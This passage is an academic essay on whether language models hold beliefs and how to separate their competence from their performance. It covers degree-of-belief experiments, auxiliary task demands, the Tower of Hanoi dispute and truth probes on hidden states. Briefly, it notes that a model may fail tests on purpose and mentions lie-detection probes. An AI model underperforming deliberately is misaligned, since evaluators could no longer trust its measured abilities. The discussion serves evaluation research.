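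Schwitzgebel also complains that insisting on a stored representation for each belief is like insisting that every extravert has an inner switch set to "E". For people, that seems a fair warning against assuming a mechanism that nobody has found. It has less force for language models, because researchers can look for such representations inside a model and try changing them.

Some systems have representations that anyone can read without using a probe to search for them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town called Smallville, where each agent combines a language model with a file of notes in English. One agent's file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited the other residents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such notes meet Fodor's requirements because they have meanings, cause behaviour and mostly fit our everyday generalizations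 about beliefs and desires.

### The best interpretation of behaviour

Interpretationists, among them Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires. Dennett calls any such system "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Like most dispositionalists, interpretationists look to behaviour, but they assign all of a system's beliefs and desires together, choosing the set that makes the most sense of everything it does. To avoid crediting thermometers with beliefs, Dennett adds that this set must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or a piece of equipment would.

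An interpreter of the Canberra case could begin with two hypotheses. The model may believe that Canberra is the capital, but something about the open question prevents it from answering correctly. Or it may believe that Sydney is the capital and say yes to almost any yes-or-no question. Asking "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" helps to distinguish them. If the model says yes again, its yes about Canberra is poor evidence that it believes Canberra is the capital.

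An interpretationist would apply the same reasoning to Villuri and colleagues' model that always answered YES. The rule "it always answers YES" predicts every answer, and adding beliefs about which conclusions are valid would not improve the predictions. Judging by those answers alone, an interpretationist should not credit the model with such beliefs, despite the probe's success.

Hidden states can still help an interpretationist choose which questions to ask next, and the answers may lead them to revise what they attribute to the model. But a signal that would not affect the model's behaviour under any conditions, even untested ones, gives them nothing to explain.

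### Predicting sixteen outputs from one degree of belief

Interpretationism has the advantage that its central claim is testable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number for each case, interpreted as a degree of belief, predicts what a model will do across many different prompts.

One study tested nine models on 500 cases from each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of hidden roles is a werewolf, and whether an outcome in a social science experiment will be higher on average in condition A than in condition B. Each case came with 16 prompts. In three of them, the models had to say how likely the outcome was, and in the other thirteen they had to make a decision.

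Most of the decision prompts came in matched sets. In one set, the first prompt told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least a third. The second said that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one, and the third offered a bet that won two points if the patient was sick and lost one otherwise. If the probability of disease is $p$, the bet pays $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ on average, which is positive when $p$ is above a third. A risk-neutral agent with a settled degree of belief should therefore make the same choice on all three prompts.

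Smolin and Wilder linked the degree of belief $z$ to the chance $P_j$ that the model takes the action in prompt $j$ with a simple formula:

$$\log\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The constant $\alpha_j$ captures how ready the model is to act on that prompt in general, and $\beta_j$ captures how sharply its choices respond to its degree of belief. The formula's simplicity matters because a flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour in a single number. In this formula, a stronger belief can only make the action more likely.

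After fitting the formula on some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder tested it on new ones. They inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second number per case made almost no difference. For the best models, the predictions also held up in a domain, or for a way of framing the decision, that had been left out of the fitting.

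The weaker models were more sensitive to wording, and often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt presented the decision as a bet. Their choices still tracked the inferred degree of belief, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have something like degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities.

The results are good evidence that "belief" is a useful description of how strong models handle one-off, yes-or-no uncertainties. They do not show that the models have beliefs on every account of what belief is, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all the results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A spreadsheet that computed a risk score from a patient's age and weight, and used it to make all sixteen choices, would also pass the test. Passing is not enough to show knowledge either, because knowledge requires truth and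 the test measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model could pass while being consistently wrong.

In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models write five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then drew five probability estimates from each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning they were drawn from. A belief may therefore belong partly to a particular conversation and not only to the model that all conversations share. The two questions about Canberra start separate conversations, so the model may believe different things in each.

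### When equal answers hide different beliefs

A degree of belief doesn't show how firmly the believer holds it. Suppose one observer has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen twenty heads in forty. An ideal observer who starts with no preference for any bias, and has seen $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, predicts heads with probability

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

so both observers say 0.5. After one more head, the first observer moves to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51.

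In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a belief's content as its current prediction and its weight as the number of new observations it is worth. They measured both in nine models. Some prompts listed 64 coin tosses individually, and others gave only the total numbers of heads and tails. For an ideal observer, the list and the totals are the same evidence. In the six models they could examine most closely, they matched list prompts with totals prompts that led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same sixteen new tosses to both prompts in each pair.

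In five of the six models the matched estimates moved by different amounts. Four models moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the totals as after the list, and one moved 2.5 times as far after the list. To put a number on this, Li and colleagues calculated the weight as

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

where $m$ is the number of new tosses, $a$ is how strongly the final estimate still depends on the old evidence, and $S$ is how strongly it depends on the new. For an ideal observer, $w$ equals the number of old tosses, 64. Across the nine models it ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the totals, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

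This seems to conflict with the coherence that Smolin and Wilder found in strong models. However, they told the models to write out their reasoning before answering, while Li and colleagues mostly asked for an immediate answer. When three of the models in Li's study did reason first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. Written reasoning may therefore account for much of the consistency in Smolin and Wilder's study, although the tasks differed too.

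Willingness to revise a belief is a disposition, so on a dispositional account the matched estimates belonged to different beliefs. Representationalists have a different problem, because a probe that recovers the current estimate does not reveal its weight. Li and colleagues computed the average difference between the hidden states that follow long and short lists, and added it to the hidden states for a short list. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the short list was still worth only 3 to 5 tosses after this addition, while the long list was worth 17. They propose that the models do not store a count of their evidence but re-estimate from the text each time they answer. They acknowledge that their support for this is mostly behavioural. If they are right, part of what we would call the model's belief lies in the prompt, where a probe on a single hidden state is unlikely to find it.

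Correct answers can also suggest a broader understanding than the model has. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence could be true but is absurd to assert, which philosophers call Moore's paradox. The models mostly recognized the oddity. They also accepted the sentence far more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so was not vouching for it.

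Zheng and colleagues then described a speaker who has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. Many of the models ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" when asked what she might say, but picked her when asked who might have said it. Some models mentioned Moore in most of their written reasoning, which suggests that they were recalling a rule about such sentences. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model computes, and the experiment concerned an imaginary speaker's beliefs, not the models' own. Still, a tester who saw only the answers to the first question would have credited these models with a firmer grasp of assertion than they showed when answering the second.

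### Whether competence and performance come apart in a language model

All of this assumes that a model's competence can differ from its performance, which the linguist Roni Katzir denied in 2023. People who stumble over nested clauses often recover when they have more time, but Katzir argued that extra time does not help language models. He gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, a doubly nested sentence about a mouse, a cat and a dog, and it could not work out who did what. When he told it to think a bit longer, it repeated that the sentence made no sense. He concluded that a model's behaviour "directly reflects" its competence, and that its failures show gaps in that competence.

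Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, proposed a place where the two could come apart. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, which for a model that predicts one word at a time is the product of the probabilities of each word given those before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

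On one view, a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to words, and its performance lies in its answers to prompts. A researcher can test a model's grasp of agreement by checking whether it gives "is" or "are" the higher probability after "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher can also quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Answering that question requires the model to report on language as well as use it.

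Hu and Levy compared two methods, reading a model's probabilities directly and asking it questions, on six models, all now old. In one experiment they checked whether a model gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", and also asked it which sentence was better English. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as asking. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. A wrong answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the grammatical rule.

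Treating a model's word probabilities as its competence works well for grammar, but the coin experiment shows that this does not generalize. When a prompt told Llama-3.1-8B how often the coin landed heads, the probability of heads as the next outcome barely changed, while the model's answers to questions about the coin followed the stated rate. If competence lay in the probabilities, the model would not know a rate that it could report. After a list of 64 tosses, however, the probabilities followed the evidence while the answers hardly did. Neither measure can therefore be equated with competence in general. Word probabilities can also miss information that a probe would find in the hidden states.

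Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, adds that Hu and Levy's contrast differs somewhat from the one linguists draw, because linguists attribute human errors to temporary conditions such as a full memory. He suggests two closer parallels. In the first, a model may misrepresent a grammatical feature on one occasion but answer correctly once researchers correct the representation. In the second, a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a worse one sometimes overriding a better one.

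Katzir was right on the narrow point that rerunning the same model on the same text yields the same probabilities, so repetition alone doesn't help. But more computation can help. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its hidden states for as many rounds as the user allows before it answers. It was given a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, which ended with someone having to buy larger jars, and it had to say what was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more, with no retraining or change to the question. Ordinary models get a similar benefit from writing out intermediate steps, as people do from pencil and paper. Telling ChatGPT to think longer was a poor test of this, because the instruction did not make the model do any more computation before it began its reply.

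### Who fixes the ideal conditions

If extra computation can reveal competence, testers have to decide how much of it to allow. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which leaves that decision open. They do require an auxiliary factor to be conceptually independent of the capacity. For example, the ability to say which of two sentences is better English is independent of the ability to follow the rules of English.

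Other cases are harder to classify. Some models can solve puzzles such as "ABC changes to ABE, so what does MNO change to?" but do worse when the alphabet is scrambled. One group of researchers concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, a separate skill that the models did badly at without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf mostly side with the second group. But someone who thinks analogical reasoning includes keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar order will disagree, and no further experiment on the models can settle what the term should cover.

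Developmental psychologists have the same problem. Schwitzgebel observes that those who think children understand something early reject the harder tests as too demanding, while those who think children understand it late reject the easier tests as too lenient. In his view, we should expect equally good tests to give different results, because a child doesn't come to know something at a single moment.

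Whoever makes the claim should therefore fix the conditions before seeing the results. The claim should specify the kinds of prompt, how much written reasoning the model may do and which tools it may use, and it should rule out anything that would teach the model the answer. In the coin experiment, none of the nine models weighed evidence reliably across formats and questions without written reasoning, but three did so almost perfectly with it. Whether it is true to say that those three can weigh evidence therefore depends on whether written reasoning is allowed, and the claim should say so.

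In the Canberra example, the claim might be that the model can tell travellers what Australia's capital is. Travellers will ask the open question, so the answer "Sydney" counts fully against that claim. If the claim is only that the model has stored the fact somewhere, its answers to other phrasings and the probe results also count as evidence. But the yes-or-no question and the text on which the researchers ran the probe both mention Canberra. Schwitzgebel recalls that, while forgetting a name, he could at one stage still have picked it out from similar ones but could no longer reliably produce it. Both results fit a model in that condition, which recognizes the right city when someone else names it.

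## Removing obstacles from the behavioural test

It makes sense to fix the behavioural test before looking at hidden states, because a poorly worded question can create a gap that looks like hidden knowledge. Suppose a probe identifies the true statement in 95% of pairs, while the model's own answers are right only 60% of the time. If a plainer question raises the model's score to 94%, the wording of the first question caused nearly all of the 35-point gap.

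Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model fail. A task demand is an extra task that the test adds to the one the tester cares about. A limit on computation gives the model too little processing to finish the original task, even without an added task. Interference occurs when one mechanism inside the model overrides another that would have produced the right answer.

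### Asking about a sentence or measuring its probability

As an example of a task demand, suppose a tester asks a model which is better English: 1) "Every child has studied" or 2) "Every child have studied". The model has to understand the question, compare the sentences and report the result as a number. Suppose a habit of answering 1 adds two points to that answer's output score, and the model's preference for the grammatical sentence adds one point to the correct answer. When the grammatical sentence comes first, 1 wins by three points. When it comes second, 1 still wins by one point. The model therefore answers 1 both times and scores 50%, the same as guessing.

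If the tester instead compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences, the habit has no effect because there are no labels, and the model gets the pair right. Shifting the cut-off between 1 and 2 would also fix this particular failure.

Hu and Levy found that probabilities usually do at least as well as questions. They tested models ranging from one with only 80 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to early versions of GPT-3.5. They used 606 sentences with the last word missing, 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and 735 pairs that tested grammar. They worded each question in three ways. Models that did better than chance on the grammar questions also did better when given both sentences together than when given each alone. None of the prompts included worked examples, which might have narrowed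 the gap between probabilities and questions.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether a demanding test hurts weak models more than strong ones, as it seems to hurt younger children more than older ones. They tested 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. In two of their tasks, word prediction and grammar, they again compared asking the model a question with measuring its probabilities directly. In the other two, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose one from a fixed set. In one item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The correct price for the coat is $1.50, though $3 is a tempting answer.

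For three of the tasks, they measured the "demand gap" as a difference in log odds:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{a_{\text{low}}}{1-a_{\text{low}}} - \log\frac{a_{\text{high}}}{1-a_{\text{high}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{low}}$ is a model's accuracy on the less demanding version and $a_{\text{high}}$ its accuracy on the more demanding one. A model that scores 90% and 75% has a gap of about 1.1. The gap generally shrank as models grew, although it stayed fairly flat in one family, Pythia. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding versions.

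Part of the gap may come from guessing. Choosing at random between $3 and $1.50 gives the right answer half the time, while writing a random price almost never does. On these problems the small models only slightly preferred the correct option, and they preferred unusual answers in general, so their scores are poor evidence of hidden ability. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer, so a smaller gap did not mean better reasoning. The grammar results are easier to interpret because guessing gives 50% under both methods.

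If the trend continues beyond 70 billion parameters, asking today's largest models which sentence is better should lower their scores only a little. Testers may have to ask, because companies often withhold the probabilities. OpenAI withdrew access to these probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

Researchers disagree about whether probabilities can substitute for answers. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues had asked models directly whether sentences were grammatical, and found low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards yes. According to Millière, a second team then compared the models' probabilities for the same sentences in matched pairs. The models did almost perfectly on most constructions but not on nested clauses, where people also performed close to chance. Dentella's group objected that researchers cannot obtain such probabilities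 from people, and that people judge whether a sentence is grammatical without comparing it with another. The objection is fair if the aim is to compare models with people, but the probabilities are better evidence of whether a model distinguishes good sentences from bad ones at all. They do not show that it can judge a single sentence on request.

### Too little computation

If Gemma 3 4B has to answer (7 × 8 + 4) × 3 − 9 immediately, it has to do all the working in one pass through its 34 layers. If it first writes 56, 60 and 180, it can use each result as input on the next pass. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass.

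Developers have since trained models to write long reasoning before they answer, and testers can control the length of that reasoning. In one experiment that Millière and Rathkopf describe, allowing more reasoning raised scores on difficult mathematics and science questions. A model's failure when it is allowed only short reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

But reasoning can also produce an answer that the model did not have when it read the question. A correct answer after reasoning can therefore show that the model can solve a sum, but may not show that it already knew the result. For the same reason, a probe that reads the hidden states after a page of reasoning should not be compared with answers that the model gave without reasoning, because some of the gap between them would come from the reasoning.

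### Mechanisms that interfere

Millière and Rathkopf's example of interference is a small transformer that learned to add as people do on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. It first memorized the answers to its training examples. It then developed a general method, but it still did poorly on new sums until the memorized answers faded.

A model can have a correct mechanism and still give a wrong answer. Suppose that on a new sum, the general method adds three points to the right answer's output score, while memorized material adds four to a wrong answer's score. The model then gives the wrong answer. If researchers remove the memorized contribution, it gives the right one, although they have taught it nothing.

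Millière and Rathkopf argue that a general method can be more than a fragile competence even if it is easily overruled, because researchers can separate it from what interferes with it and show that it works. This is a good argument that the method exists, but the best evidence comes from small networks trained on one kind of sum, and finding two separate mechanisms in a large language model is much harder. Interference is also the hardest obstacle to remove without looking inside the model, because a new prompt may change which mechanism determines the answer without revealing why.

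### Nested sentences and the missing practice trials

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to the singular and plural forms of each verb, so the models did not have to answer questions about grammar.

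In "The keys that the man holds are red", the inner verb "holds" must agree with "man" and the outer verb "are" with "keys". The models got the inner verb right almost every time. The researchers then lengthened the inner clause by three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". When a singular noun came between two plural ones, as "man" does here, the models chose the wrong inner verb, "hold", more than half the time.

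A model that had simply lost track of the noun would be right about half the time. Doing worse suggests that the plural nouns on either side biased the model towards a plural verb. In an earlier experiment with Italian sentences, people also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers have a shortcoming in recursive processing.

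The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen objected that the people had received instructions, practice sentences and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. As Millière recounts, Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a larger model from DeepMind, several example sentences before each test item. Chinchilla then made fewer errors than the people, even in the hardest conditions. Millière and Rathkopf add that models did well on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

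Lampinen changed the model as well as the prompt, but the model's size alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. GPT-3 is also far larger than GPT-2, and without examples it had failed to beat chance on the hardest condition.

Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that even after training, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. This weakens the case that people were already competent before the experiment and the models were not. A few examples are far too few to teach a model English agreement, but they might teach a model or a person a shortcut for sentences built on one template. The experiments therefore don't show how much either group knew beforehand. They do remove the evidence for a human advantage, because that advantage disappeared once the models received comparable help.

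### Fair comparison between species

Psychologists who compare infants, adults and animals have long had to deal with unequal conditions. Firestone draws on their experience to propose three rules for comparing people with machines. His cases come from programs that classify images.

The first rule is to give machines the same limits as humans. Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. But the program, unlike the human eye, receives the exact value of every pixel. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several programs, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly also reported a dog.

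Firestone's second rule is to give humans the same limits as machines. Programs that have to choose from a fixed list of labels can give answers that seem absurd, such as confidently labelling a pattern of stripes and swirls "crossword puzzle". Firestone and a colleague showed people the same patterns and gave them some of the same labels to choose from. The people agreed with the machine more often than they would have by chance.

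The third rule is to fit the task to each species, which may mean using different materials. People can recognize an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch shrinks slightly. On patches that suited people, programs' accuracy declined only gradually, which looked like a basic difference between human and machine vision. When other researchers selected patches that suited the program, its accuracy fell as sharply as people's had.

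Fair conditions do not always remove the difference between people and image networks. Researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance, although they easily learned to judge other relations, such as whether shapes touched. Firestone ruled out the limits of human eyesight as an explanation, since people did better than the networks, and a restricted list of labels, since people and networks had the same two. He concluded that the difference was probably deep, at least for networks of that type.

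Lampinen's examples made the models' test conditions more like those of the human participants, which is the purpose of all three rules. When a claim is only about a model, there is no human group to match, so the tester has to use the claim itself to decide which conditions are fair.

### The dispute over long puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers claimed in a widely reported paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), that reasoning models break down on hard puzzles. They gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models had to list every move.

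The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at around seven or eight disks. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models could not reliably follow logical steps.

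*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment drafted largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the test for the models' failures. Its clearest objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and counted the failures against the models.

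They later dropped the larger sizes, but replied that the models had mostly failed from three pairs on, and that the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. That reply is sound for the models they tested. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave only solvable versions to another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It solved the three-pair puzzle and one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy, since one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

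Lawsen's other main argument was that the models ran out of tokens, or stopped because they expected to. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12. But a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit cannot explain a collapse at that size. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models chose to stop, citing an output that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

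The two explanations predict different mistakes. A model that stops early should list only correct moves, while one that loses track should make a wrong move. Shojaee and colleagues reported that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Some answers may have been cut short, but stopping early does not explain these wrong moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the output-length explanation more directly by asking Gemini for a few moves at a time and starting each request from the position it had just reached. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length was only part of the problem. When two copies of the model worked together, they struggled from four disks upward and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

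A small, constant error rate could cause a collapse even if the model understands the puzzle. If each move is right with probability $p$, and one error ruins the answer, the chance of a perfect solution is $p^{\,2^n-1}$.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success if 99% of moves are right | Chance of success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
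| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically zero | practically zero |

This would also explain why giving the model the method did not help, since a model that already knows the method can still make mistakes applying it. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when they turned off random sampling of tokens. That rules out one source of error, but a model that always picks its highest-scoring token can still pick a wrong one.

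Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with a constant error rate, which would make early mistakes equally likely however long the puzzle was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10 disks.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. The programs suggest that the models knew the method. They are weaker evidence of reasoning, because such programs are standard exercises that were probably in the models' training data. Shojaee and colleagues rejected tool use for a related reason, comparing it to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand.

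Later work has mostly treated the errors as a reliability problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed more than a million steps without a mistake by combining several error-control methods. The whole system achieved this result, so it doesn't show that a model could do the same in one long answer. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) argues that errors build up over a long run even when each step leaves no choice to make, and treats this as separate from the difficulty of searching for a solution.

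A more informative test would also separate choosing a move from keeping track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) does this by giving the model the best strategy and asking for both the move and the resulting position. It compares a single long run with isolated steps, in which the model sees only the current position.

The Apple results are weak evidence that the models did not know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, but good evidence that they could not reliably carry out hundreds of moves unaided, which was closer to what Shojaee and colleagues meant by following logical steps. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so little can be inferred about newer models from the puzzle sizes at which these failed.

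### Which repairs to try first

It makes sense to begin with repairs that cannot teach the model anything, and leave the riskier ones until later:

1. Check that every item has a solution and that the scoring accepts every correct answer.
2. Read some of the failed outputs, to see whether the model made a mistake, ran out of room or used the wrong format.
3. Simplify the question, swap the order of the options, and compare probabilities where they are available.
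4. Allow written reasoning, if the claim permits it.
5. Add worked examples, similar in number and kind to any that people received.
6. Look for interference inside the model.

The tester should rerun the test after each change, because if the model recovers when a suspected obstacle is removed, that is one sign of a performance error. If the tester makes several changes at once, there is no way to tell which one mattered. This method also assumes that the model is trying to succeed, since a model that fails on purpose may keep failing after every change.

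Changes that remove obstacles from a test should not supply the answer in the prompt or the examples. If every example in a test of nested agreement ends with "holds", the model can copy "holds" without working out which noun the verb belongs to. A prompt that gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi tests only whether the model can copy it.

Testers can check whether the rest of the prompt reveals the answer by removing the test item and seeing if the model still gives the expected answer more often than chance. They can also change one word of the item so that the right answer changes, for example by turning "man" into "men". A model that is using the grammar should switch from "holds" to "hold", even though the examples in the prompt are unchanged.

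## Reading hidden states: what a probe shows and what it does not

A model that keeps giving wrong answers after testers fix the question may still have the right answers in its hidden states. Researchers usually look for them with a probe. Probes are easy to train, but their success is harder to interpret.

### Training a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed the usual procedure with four small models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

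1. Collect labelled statements. One of their sets had 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true.
2. Run the model on each statement and save a hidden state. They used the final full stop and saved the hidden state at every layer, which in this model means 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers.
3. Fit a classifier for each layer, using 70% of the statements.
4. Test it on the remaining 30%, and then on other kinds of statement.

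The classifier is the logistic regression described earlier, except that it subtracts the average hidden state in the training set, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, instead of adding a constant:

$$p = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}^{\top}(\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The result $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the statement being true. The fitting program adjusts the weights in $\mathbf{w}$ to reduce the average error

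$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A true statement with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most. Researchers often call $\mathbf{w}$ a truth direction, because the further a hidden state lies along it, the more likely the probe is to call the statement true.

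The best layer to probe depends on the task. Probes were almost perfect on the statements about cities from layer 4 onward, but they could read the truth of sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" only in much later layers. A researcher who tries 32 layers should choose one using statements that are not in the test set, because the best of 32 test scores will be partly due to luck.

Step 4 matters most. When Poulis and colleagues applied the early probes to statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUC in layers 4 to 10 fell to about 0, meaning the probes ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. They had probably learned whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". The original test statements could not reveal this because none contained a "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on statements both with and without "not".

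Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already found this weakness in a larger model. According to Yetman, their probes classified 72% to 97% of ordinary statements correctly but did far worse on negated versions, sometimes worse than chance.

A probe can fail on a new kind of statement even when the hidden states contain the relevant information. Poulis and colleagues trained one probe on claims about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Its AUC was only 0.57 on lists of five cities, but a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the hidden states did contain information about the longer lists, in a different direction. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the new truth direction almost perpendicular to the old one, so a probe may need retraining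 when the prompt changes.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a larger scale in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world or facts within a novel, mostly worked on other kinds but failed on some sets of lies. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one, so there was a direction that worked for all of them, even though training on a single set did not find it.

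### Finding truth without labels

To train a probe with labels, researchers need statements whose truth they know, and they may mislabel a statement that the model gets right. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to use logic instead of labels. They gave the model each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two must be true, so they searched for a direction that gave the pair probabilities adding up to one, with one of them close to zero.

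If $p^{+}$ is the probability for the Yes version and $p^{-}$ the probability for the No version, their method minimizes the average of

$$\big[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\big]^2 + \min\{p^{+}, p^{-}\}^2$$

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. The second term keeps the probe from scoring perfectly by assigning 0.5 to everything, because that answer gives a loss of 0.25. Before fitting, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average Yes state from each Yes state and the average No state from each No state, so that the probe could not simply detect which word came last.

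Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, prompts full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the accuracy of the method. This was early evidence that the correct answer can sometimes be read from hidden states when the output is wrong. However, the method does not identify which end of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

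*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any way of dividing the questions into two groups satisfies the formula as well as truth does. Suppose a probe tracks whether a question has an odd number of letters. If the number is odd, the probe gives the Yes version 1 and the No version 0, and if it is even, the probe does the reverse. Each pair adds up to one and its smaller number is zero, so the loss is zero.

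The proof does not show whether the method would learn such a useless feature in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They ended each prompt about a film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. In many runs the method learned to tell Banana from Shed perfectly and did no better than chance on whether the review was positive. In a more realistic version, the prompt reported the opinion of an expert named Alice, and the method learned her opinion instead.

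Labels would have solved the problem here, because Alice's opinion was random and therefore useless for predicting them. They help less when two features nearly always go together. If every true statement in a training set is also something most people believe, a probe trained on labels could learn to detect either truth or popular belief. Popular misconceptions would make a good test set, since they are widely believed but false.

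### Information the model may not use

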